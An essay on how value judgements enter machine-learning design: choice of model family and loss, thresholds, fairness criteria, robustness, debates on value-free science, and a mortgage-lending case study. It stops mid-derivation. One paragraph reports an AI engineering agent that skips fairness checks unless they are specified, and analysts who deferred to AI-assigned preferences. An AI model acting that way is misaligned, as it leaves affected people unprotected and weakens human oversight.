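# Normative Choices in Machine Learning Model Design and Their Effects on Fairness and Robustness

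## How a predictive model is built and where its designer must choose

A predictive model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a case into a guess about something nobody knows yet, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from past cases whose outcomes are recorded. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) lists lending, hiring, pretrial detention, child-maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility among the areas where such models inform decisions.

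Because past cases alone do not determine the rule, the designer must decide what form it can take, how to score its mistakes while the computer adjusts it, and what to do with the number it produces. Each decision can change who bears the errors (fairness) and how well the rule works when conditions change (robustness). A decision is normative to the extent that it rests on a judgement about what is good, fair or worth its drawbacks.

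### From records to a decision

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow an imaginary loan-approval model from start to finish. The bank begins with records of the income, occupation, debts and number of credit cards of, say, 1,000 past borrowers. It then picks a target, the recorded quantity that the model will predict. Suppose the target is default, with $Y=1$ for a borrower who failed to repay and $Y=0$ for one who repaid. Default is only a stand-in for what the bank presumably cares about, such as profit or responsible lending. The data may also cover only people who got loans, because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

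The team keeps 600 records for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for a final test. Next it chooses a model family, the set of functions from which training will pick one. Logistic regressions multiply each of the applicant's features by a weight, add up the results and squeeze the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Decision trees are chains of yes-or-no questions. Neural networks are layers of simple adjustable units that together can represent very intricate patterns. The team also chooses a loss function, a formula that scores each prediction against the recorded outcome. Training is then a search through the family for the function with the smallest average loss:

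$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training records (600), $x_i$ is the facts about borrower $i$, and $y_i$ is what that borrower did. The candidate function is $f$, so $f(x_i)$ is its prediction for borrower $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss function, which returns a larger number for a worse prediction. The sign $\sum$ adds up the losses of all $n$ borrowers. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in an earlier version of their framework titled *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the same thing as an expected loss over $\hat{P}$, where the hat marks the distribution as that of the training data. Training makes errors small on the records the bank holds, but future applicants may differ from the borrowers in those records.

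The finished model gives each new applicant a score, such as 0.3. The bank sets a threshold, refuses everyone who scores above it and lends to the rest, and only at this last step does the model affect applicants.

### The model family

Suppose 30% of borrowers default at age 25, 10% at 45 and 30% at 65, with equally many borrowers at each age. If the designer allows only straight lines, the one with the lowest squared error (the square of the gap between prediction and outcome) is flat and predicts the average, 23.3%, for everyone. Tilting it to fit one end better would make it fit the other end worse. The model therefore predicts more than twice the true risk for 45-year-olds and understates the risk for everyone else. More data would not fix this, because a straight line cannot follow the pattern. A logistic regression on age alone fails in the same way because its curve can only rise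 or only fall, while a decision tree that splits the ages at 35 and 55 gets all three groups right.

Enni and Assent (2021) make the general point in *Learning by Design* that many models are consistent with any given data set, so choosing one takes a prior preference, called an inductive bias. A linear model is biased towards patterns that a weighted sum can express. More flexible model families need more data and computation, and they can fit coincidences in the training records as if they were real patterns. A designer can also keep a linear model and add age squared as a feature, but must first suspect that the relationship between age and the outcome is curved.

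### The loss function

Suppose three past borrowers have identical recorded facts, but two cost the bank nothing and the third cost it 10 thousand dollars. The model must predict the same cost for all three, $c$ thousand dollars. Under squared error, the total loss is $c^2+c^2+(10-c)^2$, which is smallest at $c=10/3$, or about 3.3. Under absolute error, which is the size of the gap between the predicted and actual cost, the total is $c+c+(10-c)=10+c$ for any $c$ between 0 and 10, which is smallest at $c=0$.

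For the same three records, the best prediction is the mean, 3.3, under squared error and the median, 0, under absolute error. A bank that sets aside 3.3 for each such borrower will have the right total but the wrong amount for every borrower. A prediction of 0 is right for two of them and misses the 10 entirely. If the 10 had been 100, the squared-error prediction would have risen to 33.3 and the absolute-error prediction would have stayed at 0. This is the kind of difference that *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) refers to when it describes some losses as more robust to outliers. Whether that robustness is desirable depends on whether the outlier is a typing error or a real borrower's record.

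For yes-or-no outcomes, a common loss function is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a borrower defaults, a predicted default probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The average in the formula also counts every record equally. If a group makes up 5% of the records, cutting its error rate by 20 percentage points lowers the overall rate by one point, about as much as cutting everyone else's error rate by one point. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, warns that training may therefore favour the majority to the detriment of the minority. The obvious remedy is reweighting, which multiplies each borrower's loss by a number $w_i$ that is larger for the small group,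 but the designer must then choose how much larger to make it.

### Reading the score

Where should the threshold go? Suppose that turning away a good borrower costs $c_{FP}$ and lending to a defaulter costs $c_{FN}$. If an applicant will default with probability $p$, refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and lending has one of $p\,c_{FN}$. Refusing is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

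With equal costs the threshold is 1/2, the case that the textbook chapter *Classification* works through. If a default costs the bank four times as much as a lost customer, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the bank refuses the applicant with a score of 0.3. This calculation leaves out the applicant's own losses unless somebody adds them. Those losses vary with the purpose of the loan, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that losing a loan for education differs from losing one for a vacation home.

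In a court, the score might be the estimated chance that a defendant will be rearrested before trial. One court could release everyone under 0.4, another could monitor everyone between 0.2 and 0.5, and a stricter one could detain everyone above 0.25. Even if all three used the same model, a defendant with a score of 0.3 would be released by the first, monitored by the second and detained by the third. The set of available actions is also a choice. Mitchell and colleagues mention text-message reminders of court dates and help with transport as alternatives that most formal treatments leave out. If a court considers only release and detention, defendants won't be offered this help, whatever the threshold.

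### Counting the errors

The bank's 300 test records all come from people who received loans, so the bank knows whether each person defaulted and can compare the model's decisions with those outcomes. If 60 of the 300 people defaulted, the base rate, the share of a group in which the outcome occurs, is 20%. We write $D=1$ if the model would have refused the loan and $D=0$ if it would have approved it.

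| | Defaulted ($Y=1$) | Repaid ($Y=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse ($D=1$)** | True positive: 40 | False positive: 40 |
| **Lend ($D=0$)** | False negative: 20 | True negative: 200 |

"Positive" here means only that the model flagged the case. Some writers on lending count repayment as the positive outcome, which swaps "false positive" and "false negative" and causes much confusion.

The false positive rate, $P(D=1\mid Y=0)$, is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. In the table it is 40 out of 240, or about 17%. The false negative rate, $P(D=0\mid Y=1)$, is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The false discovery rate, $P(Y=0\mid D=1)$, is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, which is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If a lender refused everyone flagged, the same 40 people would make up one in six good borrowers and half of all refusals. Mitchell and colleagues associate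 rates conditioned on the true outcome with the standpoint of the people judged, and rates conditioned on the decision with the decision-maker's.

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, 240 out of 300, or 80%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a bank which lent to everybody would also be right 240 times. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University split the overall error rate into its parts:

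$$P(D\neq Y)=P(D=1\mid Y=0)\,P(Y=0)+P(D=0\mid Y=1)\,P(Y=1)$$

With the numbers above, that is $0.167\times0.8+0.333\times0.2=0.2$. When the outcome is rare, the false negative rate is multiplied by a small base rate, so a model can miss most of the cases that matter with hardly any loss of accuracy.

Calibration concerns the score $S$ itself. A score is calibrated if, for each value $s$, a fraction $s$ of the cases that receive it turn out positive: $P(Y=1\mid S=s)=s$. For example, three in ten borrowers with a calibrated score of 0.3 default. *Classification* cautions against treating this group rate as a fact about any individual borrower. Calibration also doesn't ensure that a score helps a lender choose between borrowers. If one in five borrowers in the test set defaults, a model that gives every borrower a score of 0.2 is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them.

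### Three ways for groups to be equal

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria of fairness, and the same chapter reduces them to three basic ones. Let $A$ be the group a person belongs to, and let $a$ and $b$ be any two groups.

Equal selection rates (also "demographic parity") means that the model flags the same share of each group:

$$P(D=1\mid A=a)=P(D=1\mid A=b)$$

The usual complaint is that this criterion leaves out the outcome $Y$. A firm could hire from two groups at the same rate but select carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The second group's hires would then do worse and acquire a bad record. But leaving $Y$ out is an advantage if the bank or the court measures $Y$ badly, or measures it worse for one group.

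Equal error rates means that people with the same outcome face the same chance of a mistake, whatever their group:

$$P(D=1\mid Y=0,A=a)=P(D=1\mid Y=0,A=b)$$

$$P(D=0\mid Y=1,A=a)=P(D=0\mid Y=1,A=b)$$

Critics of requiring equal error rates across groups object that even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates where base rates differ, so equalizing them can mean serving some group worse than the model could have. Equalizing them also generally requires a different threshold for each group. Defenders reply that the criterion at least makes clear who is harmed by the model's mistakes.

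Equal calibration means that a score stands for the same frequency in every group:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=b)=s$$

Ordinary training often produces equal calibration across groups, even when the designer doesn't aim for it. *Classification* describes a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose outputs the program averages) that predicts income from census records in California, Texas and Florida. With no special effort, its scores were close to calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups and for men and women. Equal calibration is therefore perhaps not much of an achievement. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a model cannot in general have both equal calibration and equal error rates, so its designer must choose between them.

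### Robustness

People use "robust" for several properties, and a model can have one without the others. All of them concern how well a model maintains its performance on cases that differ from its training data.

Robustness to changed populations concerns how well a model works on a population other than the one it was trained on. Suresh and Guttag note, for example, that data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. The loss that matters is then the average over some new distribution $Q$, but training minimized the average only over $\hat{P}$.

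Robustness to under-represented groups can fail even when the population doesn't change. If pregnant people are 5% of the adults in a medical data set, a model will probably be less accurate for them even with perfect sampling, because it has fewer examples to learn from. The natural measure is worst-group error, $\max_a P(D\neq Y\mid A=a)$, the highest error rate of any group, which can be very high even when the average error is low.

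A model may face an opponent who slightly changes an input to get a different output, for example by adjusting a few pixels in an image or rearranging debts before applying for a loan. Robustness to such changes is measured by the largest loss that any permitted change $\delta$ can cause, $\max_{\delta}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)$, and the designer must decide which changes are permitted.

### Why better data is not enough

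People most often explain an unfair model by saying that its data were biased. They are often right, and collecting more data sometimes fixes the problem. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses too many heart attacks in women. She adds records of more women, and the model improves. Her colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that rates women lower, but it doesn't help because his model is trained to predict human ratings, and the added ratings contain the same prejudice.

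In the colleague's case one can still blame the data, loosely speaking, but not in the experiment Bell and Sagun (2022) report in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*. They gave an image-recognition network two groups of pictures, equal in number, with no association between group and correct answer. One group was easy (telling flowers from aquatic mammals) and the other hard (telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores). The network did better on the easy group when trained on each separately, and the gap was wider when it was trained on both together. The size of the effect varied with the network's design, number of parameters and training time. Bell and Sagun also found wider-than-expected gaps between racial groups in guessing age from faces, and between household income levels in recognising objects.

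Data still matters. Bell and Sagun themselves got encouraging early results from collecting extra examples of the harder group, but a designer could only know which group that was after training a model. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) attributes unfairness to the interaction between data and modelling choices, which seems sensible. The habit of blaming data alone persists, though. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), Black, Naidu and colleagues gave 37 graduate students a lecture on how choices at every stage can cause harm, then asked them to diagnose an example. Several teams still answered "biased data" and recommended collecting more data.

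Language models now make some of these choices or influence the people who do. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) describes tests of AIDE, an AI agent that builds predictive models, running on two older OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and o4-mini. When the instructions did not mention fairness, or only asked the agent to be fair with respect to skin tone, it never computed a fairness metric. When the instructions specified methods, all seven runs included some intervention, often reweighting by skin tone, but the results got no fairer. Human review may be a weak check on such defaults. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned preferences to AI assistants, and expert analysts followed those preferences in 86% of choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations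 and weighting.

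## Can a learning method be designed without value judgements?

People who defend predictive models as objective usually accept that someone must choose the model family, the loss function and the threshold. They claim that a careful designer could make all these choices on grounds of truth and accuracy alone. Philosophers call such grounds epistemic and contrast them with social, ethical and political values.

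Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that even a superhuman engineer, indifferent to profit and every other worldly pressure, could not build a value-free learning program for use in the real world. Defenders of the "value-free" ideal that Johnson criticizes accept that values decide which problems people study, and object only when social values enter the step from evidence to conclusion.

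### How sure is sure enough?

The best-known argument against the value-free ideal concerns inductive risk, which is the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of doing science.

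Johnson adapts an example of Rudner's about belt buckles. Suppose tests leave a 1% chance that a batch is faulty. If the buckles are for trousers, and selling a faulty batch is no worse than scrapping a good one, the maker should sell whenever the chance of a fault is below 50%. If they are for seat belts, and selling a faulty batch is 999 times worse than scrapping a good one, the limit falls to 0.1%. A 1% chance of a fault is therefore low enough to sell the trouser buckles but too high to sell the seat-belt buckles. Similarly, Johnson observes that a program that recognises human shapes with 75% accuracy would be tolerable for switching office lights but not for helping a self-driving car avoid pedestrians.

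Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research, since researchers also run inductive risks when they choose a method, accept data or interpret an ambiguous observation. According to Johnson, Douglas later added that scientists have a duty not to make reckless or negligent claims because the public treats them as authorities.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it applies only when someone accepts a conclusion or acts on one. It doesn't determine whose losses should count or who should assign values to them.

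### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, only report how probable they are. Take the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. If it were false, a doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey would face very different losses, so no single verdict would suit them both. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each can combine it with their own possible losses to decide whether to use the vaccine.

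Credit scoring seems well suited to this arrangement, since lenders can apply different thresholds to the same score. Jeffrey was apparently less sure of the proposal than many who cite it. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, relays the observation that Jeffrey presented it as a view that "we seem to have been driven to" and that has great difficulties.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, which could also be wrong, with consequences. Defenders of Jeffrey call this a confusion, since having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. Their opponents answer that real scientists don't already have exact probabilities in mind and have to construct them.

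Designing a learning method can involve choices that the data don't settle. Suppose 2 of 20 past borrowers of some kind defaulted, a raw frequency of 10%. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary default and one imaginary repayment, which gives 3 out of 22, or 13.6%. A bank with a threshold of 12% would lend on the first estimate and refuse on the second. Choosing between them isn't automatically an ethical choice, because a statistician may have good reason to expect one to be closer to the truth. Without such a reason, though, the choice still favours somebody.

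Johnson concedes that computers may come closer than people to the ideal reasoner who simply has probabilities, but leaves the question open. Even if they do, few learning programs would avoid value judgements, because most of those in use go on to classify cases, and often to act on them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but reaches the same conclusion about people who advise governments. Steele's argument rests partly on the form in which advisers have to communicate and on the difference between private and public decisions.

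Jeffrey's division of labour works when the model produces a trustworthy probability and its users choose their own thresholds. It fails when the training itself weights errors by how bad the designer judges them to be.

### Error costs inside the loss

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts patients into "ill" and "healthy" without giving a probability. Of 100 patients in the records, 10 are ill. Rule A misses 4 of the ill patients and flags 2 healthy ones. Rule B misses 1 ill patient and flags 12 healthy ones.

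| | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Loss if both cost 1 | Loss if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule A** | 4 | 2 | 6 | 42 |
| **Rule B** | 1 | 12 | 13 | 22 |

Training picks rule A if it weights a missed illness and a false alarm equally, but rule B if it weights a missed illness ten times as heavily. The two rules tie when the ratio $r$ of these weights satisfies $4r+2=r+12$, so the choice depends on whether a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The 100 records don't show how much worse a miss is. A doctor who receives only the finished program can't undo the designer's choice by moving a threshold, because the program doesn't produce a score.

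According to Sterkenburg's summary, Karaca argues that social values enter the construction of yes-or-no classifiers mainly through the costs assigned to different errors. Karaca sees training with equal costs as merely pursuing accuracy. Sterkenburg disagrees, and seems right to, because counting every error as 1 is also a choice of cost ratio, and no fact about the patients requires it.

This argument also has limits, because counting the errors of A and B takes no value judgement once somebody has fixed the ratio and the set of patients. Two people who disagree about how bad a missed illness is can still agree on every number in the first two columns.

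### Data that fit too many rules

Inductive risk concerns the consequences of being wrong. A separate argument starts from the fact that data alone can't select a model, which philosophers call underdetermination.

If a bank knows only whether each applicant has a job and whether they own a home, it can distinguish four kinds of applicant. We assume for simplicity that applicants of the same kind behave alike. The bank's records cover only people with both a job and a home, who repaid, and people with neither, who defaulted. The rules "people with jobs repay" and "homeowners repay" both fit these records perfectly, but they disagree about applicants who have only a job or only a home. Each of those two groups could repay or default, which gives four possibilities.

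| Job, no home | Home, no job | "Jobs" rule: correct out of 2 | "Homes" rule: correct out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays | Repays | 1 | 1 |
| Repays | Defaults | 2 | 0 |
| Defaults | Repays | 0 | 2 |
| Defaults | Defaults | 1 | 1 |

Each rule gets one of the two unseen kinds right on average, and so would any other rule, because each unseen kind repays in exactly half of the possibilities. This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, which David Wolpert published in 1996. If every possible world counts equally, no learning method beats any other on cases it hasn't seen.

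However, counting every world equally is a strong assumption. It amounts to assuming that the world is random and that nobody can learn from experience, which Sterkenburg objects begs the question. Other versions of the theorem don't need this assumption and show only that every learning method does badly in some possible situation. In the table, the "jobs" rule fails completely in the third row and the "homes" rule in the second. This weaker result still shows that no method can work without assumptions about the world.

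In 2021 Dotan used the theorem to argue that social values have an essential role in choosing theories. Sterkenburg sets the argument out in three steps. First, without assumptions about the problem, expected accuracy can't discriminate between hypotheses. Second, other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, then need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, and it is hard to see what purely epistemic one remains. Third, non-epistemic values are natural candidates to provide that justification. Part of the argument's appeal is that a mathematical theorem doesn't depend on the history or politics of any particular science.

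The last step of the argument is weak. A loan officer who has seen in other towns that income matters more than property has reason to think the "jobs" rule is true, and therefore to prefer it. More generally, Sterkenburg points out that designers can choose assumptions because they expect them to be accurate for the problem at hand. Even if nothing ultimately justifies such expectations, as a sceptic might reply, social values don't justify them either, because wanting homeowners to get loans is not evidence that they repay them.

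### Is simplicity neutral?

Johnson argues from underdetermination to values in a different way. Since data alone never determine a conclusion, every field relies on further assumptions and preferences. In 1977, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five respectable ones: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A designer who wanted to be value-free could try to follow only this list. Johnson gives two arguments that this won't work, both developed from the work of the philosopher Helen Longino.

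The justification argument concerns the designer's reasons for preferring the items on Kuhn's list. Even a preference for consistency with accepted theories, which sounds purely epistemic, has social aims behind it. Longino proposed novelty as a rival virtue because many accepted theories had helped to keep women invisible, so whether someone favours consistency or novelty will depend on whether they are content with those theories or want to replace them. A model builder faces a similar question when choosing between a simple model with a fixed number of parameters and a more flexible one. Johnson argues that the builder, to defend the choice, will probably have to mention what the program is for and where people will use it, and those facts are partly social.

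The constitutive argument is that even a designer who sincerely cares only about simplicity can adopt social values along with it. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien. The American drug regulator approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored average differences in metabolism. Some twenty years later, research on driving found that women had been taking nearly twice the dose they should have, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Assuming one kind of patient was simpler than assuming two, and in a society that treated men as the standard case, that patient was male.

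The Ambien researchers made a factual mistake, and better science would have corrected it without any change of values. But this doesn't explain why they simplified away this difference and not some other, and Johnson's argument is strongest on that point. The case shows that a preference for simplicity can carry a social assumption, though it is less clear that every use of simplicity must carry one.

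Johnson also applies the constitutive argument to loss functions. A loss function should approximate the real harm of a wrong prediction, and that harm has many dimensions that depend on how a society is arranged. A designer who represents the harm faithfully therefore also reproduces that arrangement in the loss function.

### Sterkenburg's reply

Sterkenburg's December 2025 paper is the most detailed reply to this line of argument. Sterkenburg agrees that practical design always brings in non-epistemic judgements, but denies that this follows so directly from underdetermination, and wants to give proper weight to the epistemic reasons for design choices.

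Calling a design choice "value-laden" could mean that values caused it or that it affects things people value. In either sense, the claim that design is value-laden is trivial, since everyone who starts a project wants something and every deployed model has effects. Sterkenburg therefore adopts the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between motivating reasons, which actually move a person to choose, and justifying reasons, which support a choice whether or not they moved anybody. Ward imagines a politician who owns a nursing home and votes for more generous health benefits for the elderly. The money is the motivating reason, but the unfairness of the present system may be a good justifying reason. Similarly, an engineer might choose logistic regression because it is quick to build, although the best justification is that risk rises steadily with debt.

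Sterkenburg then splits a learning method into a general rule and a set of assumptions about the domain. In Bayesian learning, the general rule is to start with a probability for each hypothesis and revise it by probability theory as evidence arrives. Philosophers defend this rule by arguing that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, or will be less accurate than they could have been. The assumptions are the starting probabilities. For example, a chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can infer the crystal form of all samples of a salt from one. The chemist holds this belief, which may be false, as a claim about crystals.

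For the classifiers in ordinary use, the general rule is to pick the function in the model family that makes the fewest errors on the training records. Let $H$ be the model family, $\hat f$ the function that training picks and $R(f)$ the probability that $f$ gets a new case wrong. If $H$ is restricted enough and there are enough records, then

$$P\Big(R(\hat f)\le \min_{f\in H}R(f)+\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

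Training will very probably (with probability at least $1-\delta$) find a function almost as good (within $\varepsilon$) as the best one in the family. The designer can make $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as small as desired by collecting more records. The result holds for any process that generates the cases, as long as the records and the new cases are all drawn independently from it.

This guarantee gives designers a reason to restrict the model family even if they have no aesthetic or social preference for simplicity, because the restriction is a condition for the guarantee. An engineer in any country can rely on the proof. But the guarantee only compares $\hat f$ with the rest of its family. If borrowers' risk falls and then rises with age, a bank that considers only straight lines will reliably find the best one, but it will still be a bad model. To choose a family that contains a good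 function, the designer needs assumptions about borrowers.

Sterkenburg's worked example is a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989, using postcodes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. The program is a convolutional neural network, which applies the same detectors for small features, such as edges, across the whole image. This design has good epistemic motivations, because it reflects knowledge about shapes. A detector that is useful in one corner is probably useful in another, and a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left.

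LeCun's group wanted to reduce the number of misread digits. But the training algorithm needs a loss that changes smoothly as the network changes, and a count of mistakes changes in jumps, so they used squared error instead. They also had to choose the network's random starting weights and the shape of its units' response. None of these choices followed from facts about digits, and the group made many of them for convenience.

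Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience counts as a value, and the extent of the paper's concession depends on the answer. Choosing a loss function because it is easy to compute involves no obvious ethical reason, but it can still have ethical effects. A bank that adopts squared error for its smoothness will predict average losses, whereas with absolute error it would predict median losses, and this difference may change who gets a loan.

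The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that epistemic reasons reduce to social ones, but it is less useful for deployed systems. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the digit example contains no clearly social values partly because the analysis isolates the learning algorithm from the rest of the project. Biddle studied tools that predict reoffending and found value judgements at six stages, from framing the problem to deployment. The theory is also less secure for modern deep learning, where very large networks often work well without following the classical advice to restrict the family. Sterkenburg doesn't try to answer the argument from inductive risk, which philosophers generally regard as the strongest argument against the value-free ideal.

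### Stating the problem or solving it

Another way to keep values out of learning is to apply them beforehand. Sterkenburg suggests that a loss function, or a fairness criterion built into one, may belong to the statement of the problem. The hospital first decides that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm. It then asks which rule will have the smallest loss on future patients, an inductive question it can answer on epistemic grounds. On this view, choosing the ratio would resemble choosing a research topic, which defenders of the value-free ideal have always allowed values to influence.

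Sterkenburg later qualifies this. In the digit program, LeCun's group chose squared error because their method of solution required it, so the solution helped to determine the problem. Even where problem and solution can be cleanly separated, doing so only moves the value judgement to an earlier stage, and the ill patient whom rule A misses is no better off.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, examine how people state optimisation problems. Such a problem has an objective to maximise or minimise, decision variables that the solver may change, and constraints that the solution must satisfy. All three contain normative commitments. A decision variable implies a view about who controls what: a model that treats a regulator's fine as a single adjustable number leaves out the deliberation that produces real fines. A constraint, unlike an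 objective, gives no reason to do more than it requires. If a developer must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats, the most profitable plan will tend to include exactly that minimum. To plan bus routes, a city could ask private firms to maximise profit while guaranteeing some access to poor neighbourhoods, or ask a public agency to maximise access within a budget. These two formulations can produce very different routes.

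Laufer and colleagues also warn against treating "optimal" as a justification. Replacing "minimise" with "maximise" makes the worst decision the optimal one. More generally, anybody can make any decision the solution to some optimisation problem by choosing a suitable objective and narrow enough constraints. Most of their examples come from logistics and management, but the point applies directly to training, which is an optimisation. They argue that people neglect the normative commitments involved, not that these are always bad. They note that designers sometimes choose a loss simply because it is easy to work with.

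### Setting priorities before or after the search

If a designer cares about several things, someone has to decide how much each matters. Suppose a bank could build four models and knows each one's overall error rate and the gap between its false positive rates for two groups.

| Model | Error rate | Gap between groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | 10% | 12 |
| **Q** | 12% | 6 |
| **R** | 13% | 8 |
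| **S** | 18% | 1 |

Model R has a higher error rate and a larger gap than Q, so nobody who cares only about these two measures should choose it. The other three are Pareto optimal, meaning no available model improves on them on one measure without being worse on the other. To choose among them, the bank could minimise the error rate plus $\lambda$ times the gap, where $\lambda$ is the number of points of error it would accept to close the gap by one point. It would then choose P with $\lambda=0.2$, Q with $\lambda=1$ and S with $\lambda=2$.

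Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, separates two easily confused decisions. The first is whether the bank states its priorities before the search for models or after seeing the options. The second, Champion's main subject, is whether those priorities steer the search. A steered search fixes a parameter such as $\lambda$ and looks for the one best model, while an unsteered search maps the whole set of Pareto-optimal models. The decisions are separate because a bank could also run a steered search many times with different values of $\lambda$ and choose at the end.

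Champion argues that steered and unsteered searches both reliably find Pareto-optimal models, so the choice between them must rest on other considerations. The evidence includes experiments by Liu and Vicente on predicting salaries while reducing disparities. Their unsteered method did better in some regions when the disparity concerned gender, and the steered one did better in some regions when it concerned race. A steered search takes less computation to find a single model, while an unsteered search gives finer control over the trade-off and is easier to update when new data arrive. The evidence that the two perform equally well is weaker for harder problems whose loss has many separate low points, as it does for neural networks. Liu and Vicente could not get good enough results from the steered method on such problems to compare the two.

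Champion's brief discussion of timing is sensible. Decision-makers with clear requirements can state them first, while those who can't put a number on their priorities may learn from seeing the options. Moving from P to Q narrows the gap by 6 points and adds 2 points of error, while moving on to S narrows it by 5 more and adds another 6. Many people who couldn't have chosen a value for $\lambda$ in advance would stop at Q. The table doesn't show whether they should, since a person wrongly refused under Q might reasonably think that a gap of 6 points is still too large.

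*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* takes it as settled that machine learning involves values and compares ways of telling their legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. Some proposals name acceptable values, such as fairness, and others look at the consequences. The paper itself proposes asking whether the resulting system is adequate for its purpose in the place where people will use it. It also describes Douglas's view that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but may not count directly as reasons to accept or reject a claim. Under that rule, a bank could demand stronger evidence before refusing a loan for education, but its preference not to lend to an applicant could not be a reason to raise their estimated risk.

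## Mortgage default: replacing logistic regression with more flexible models

A lender that predicts mortgage default with logistic regression can switch to a random forest without changing the data or target. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal*, estimated how this switch would affect different racial groups of American mortgage borrowers. They found that the more flexible model would approve slightly more people in every group, but that White and Asian borrowers would gain more than Black and Hispanic borrowers.

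### A hypothetical lender

The study links two sets of records on about 10 million mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. One contains each borrower's race, ethnicity and income, and the other contains the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and whether the borrower kept up the payments. Default means falling at least 90 days behind within three years. About 2% of borrowers or fewer defaulted in every group.

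The lender in the study is simulated. The researchers trained both kinds of model on past loans and compared the predictions, but did not observe what happened to customers when a real bank changed its model. Neither model had race as an input in the main comparison. The data include only loans that real lenders had approved, so refused applicants are missing.

The logistic regression grouped credit scores into 20-point bands, incomes into 25,000-dollar bands and loan-to-value ratios into 5-point bands, with a separate weight for each band, so it could fit a curved relationship between default and any one of these variables. But it couldn't capture, for example, a low credit score mattering more at a low income than at a high one. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can find such combinations without anyone specifying them.

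In slides from September 2020, Fuster and colleagues report that the forest's $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, was 14.3% higher than logistic regression's on loans held back for testing. The absolute gain was small, because default is rare and hard to predict and $R^2$ was only about 3% for either model.

Another measure is the AUC (area under the curve). Pick one defaulter and one repayer at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the defaulter the higher risk score, with ties counting as half:

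$$\text{AUC}=P(S_{\text{default}}>S_{\text{repay}})+\tfrac12 P(S_{\text{default}}=S_{\text{repay}})$$

Both mortgage models had an AUC of about 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The forest was ahead by less than 0.01. The test loans came from the same years as the training loans, so the comparison doesn't show which model would have performed better in a different housing market.

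Accuracy improved modestly, but the predictions for individual borrowers changed considerably. *Predictably unequal*, the authors' summary for the Stone Centre, reports that the forest rated about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers as safer than the regression had, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

### Why a better predictor creates losers

Write $\hat p_{\text{old}}$ for a borrower's predicted risk under the restricted model family, $\hat p_{\text{new}}$ for the prediction under the wider one, and $u$ for the difference. If training minimises squared error and the old family consists of weighted sums, as linear models do, $u$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with the old prediction. Otherwise the old model could have reduced its error by shifting or stretching its own predictions. It follows that

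$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_{\text{new}})=\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_{\text{old}})+\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

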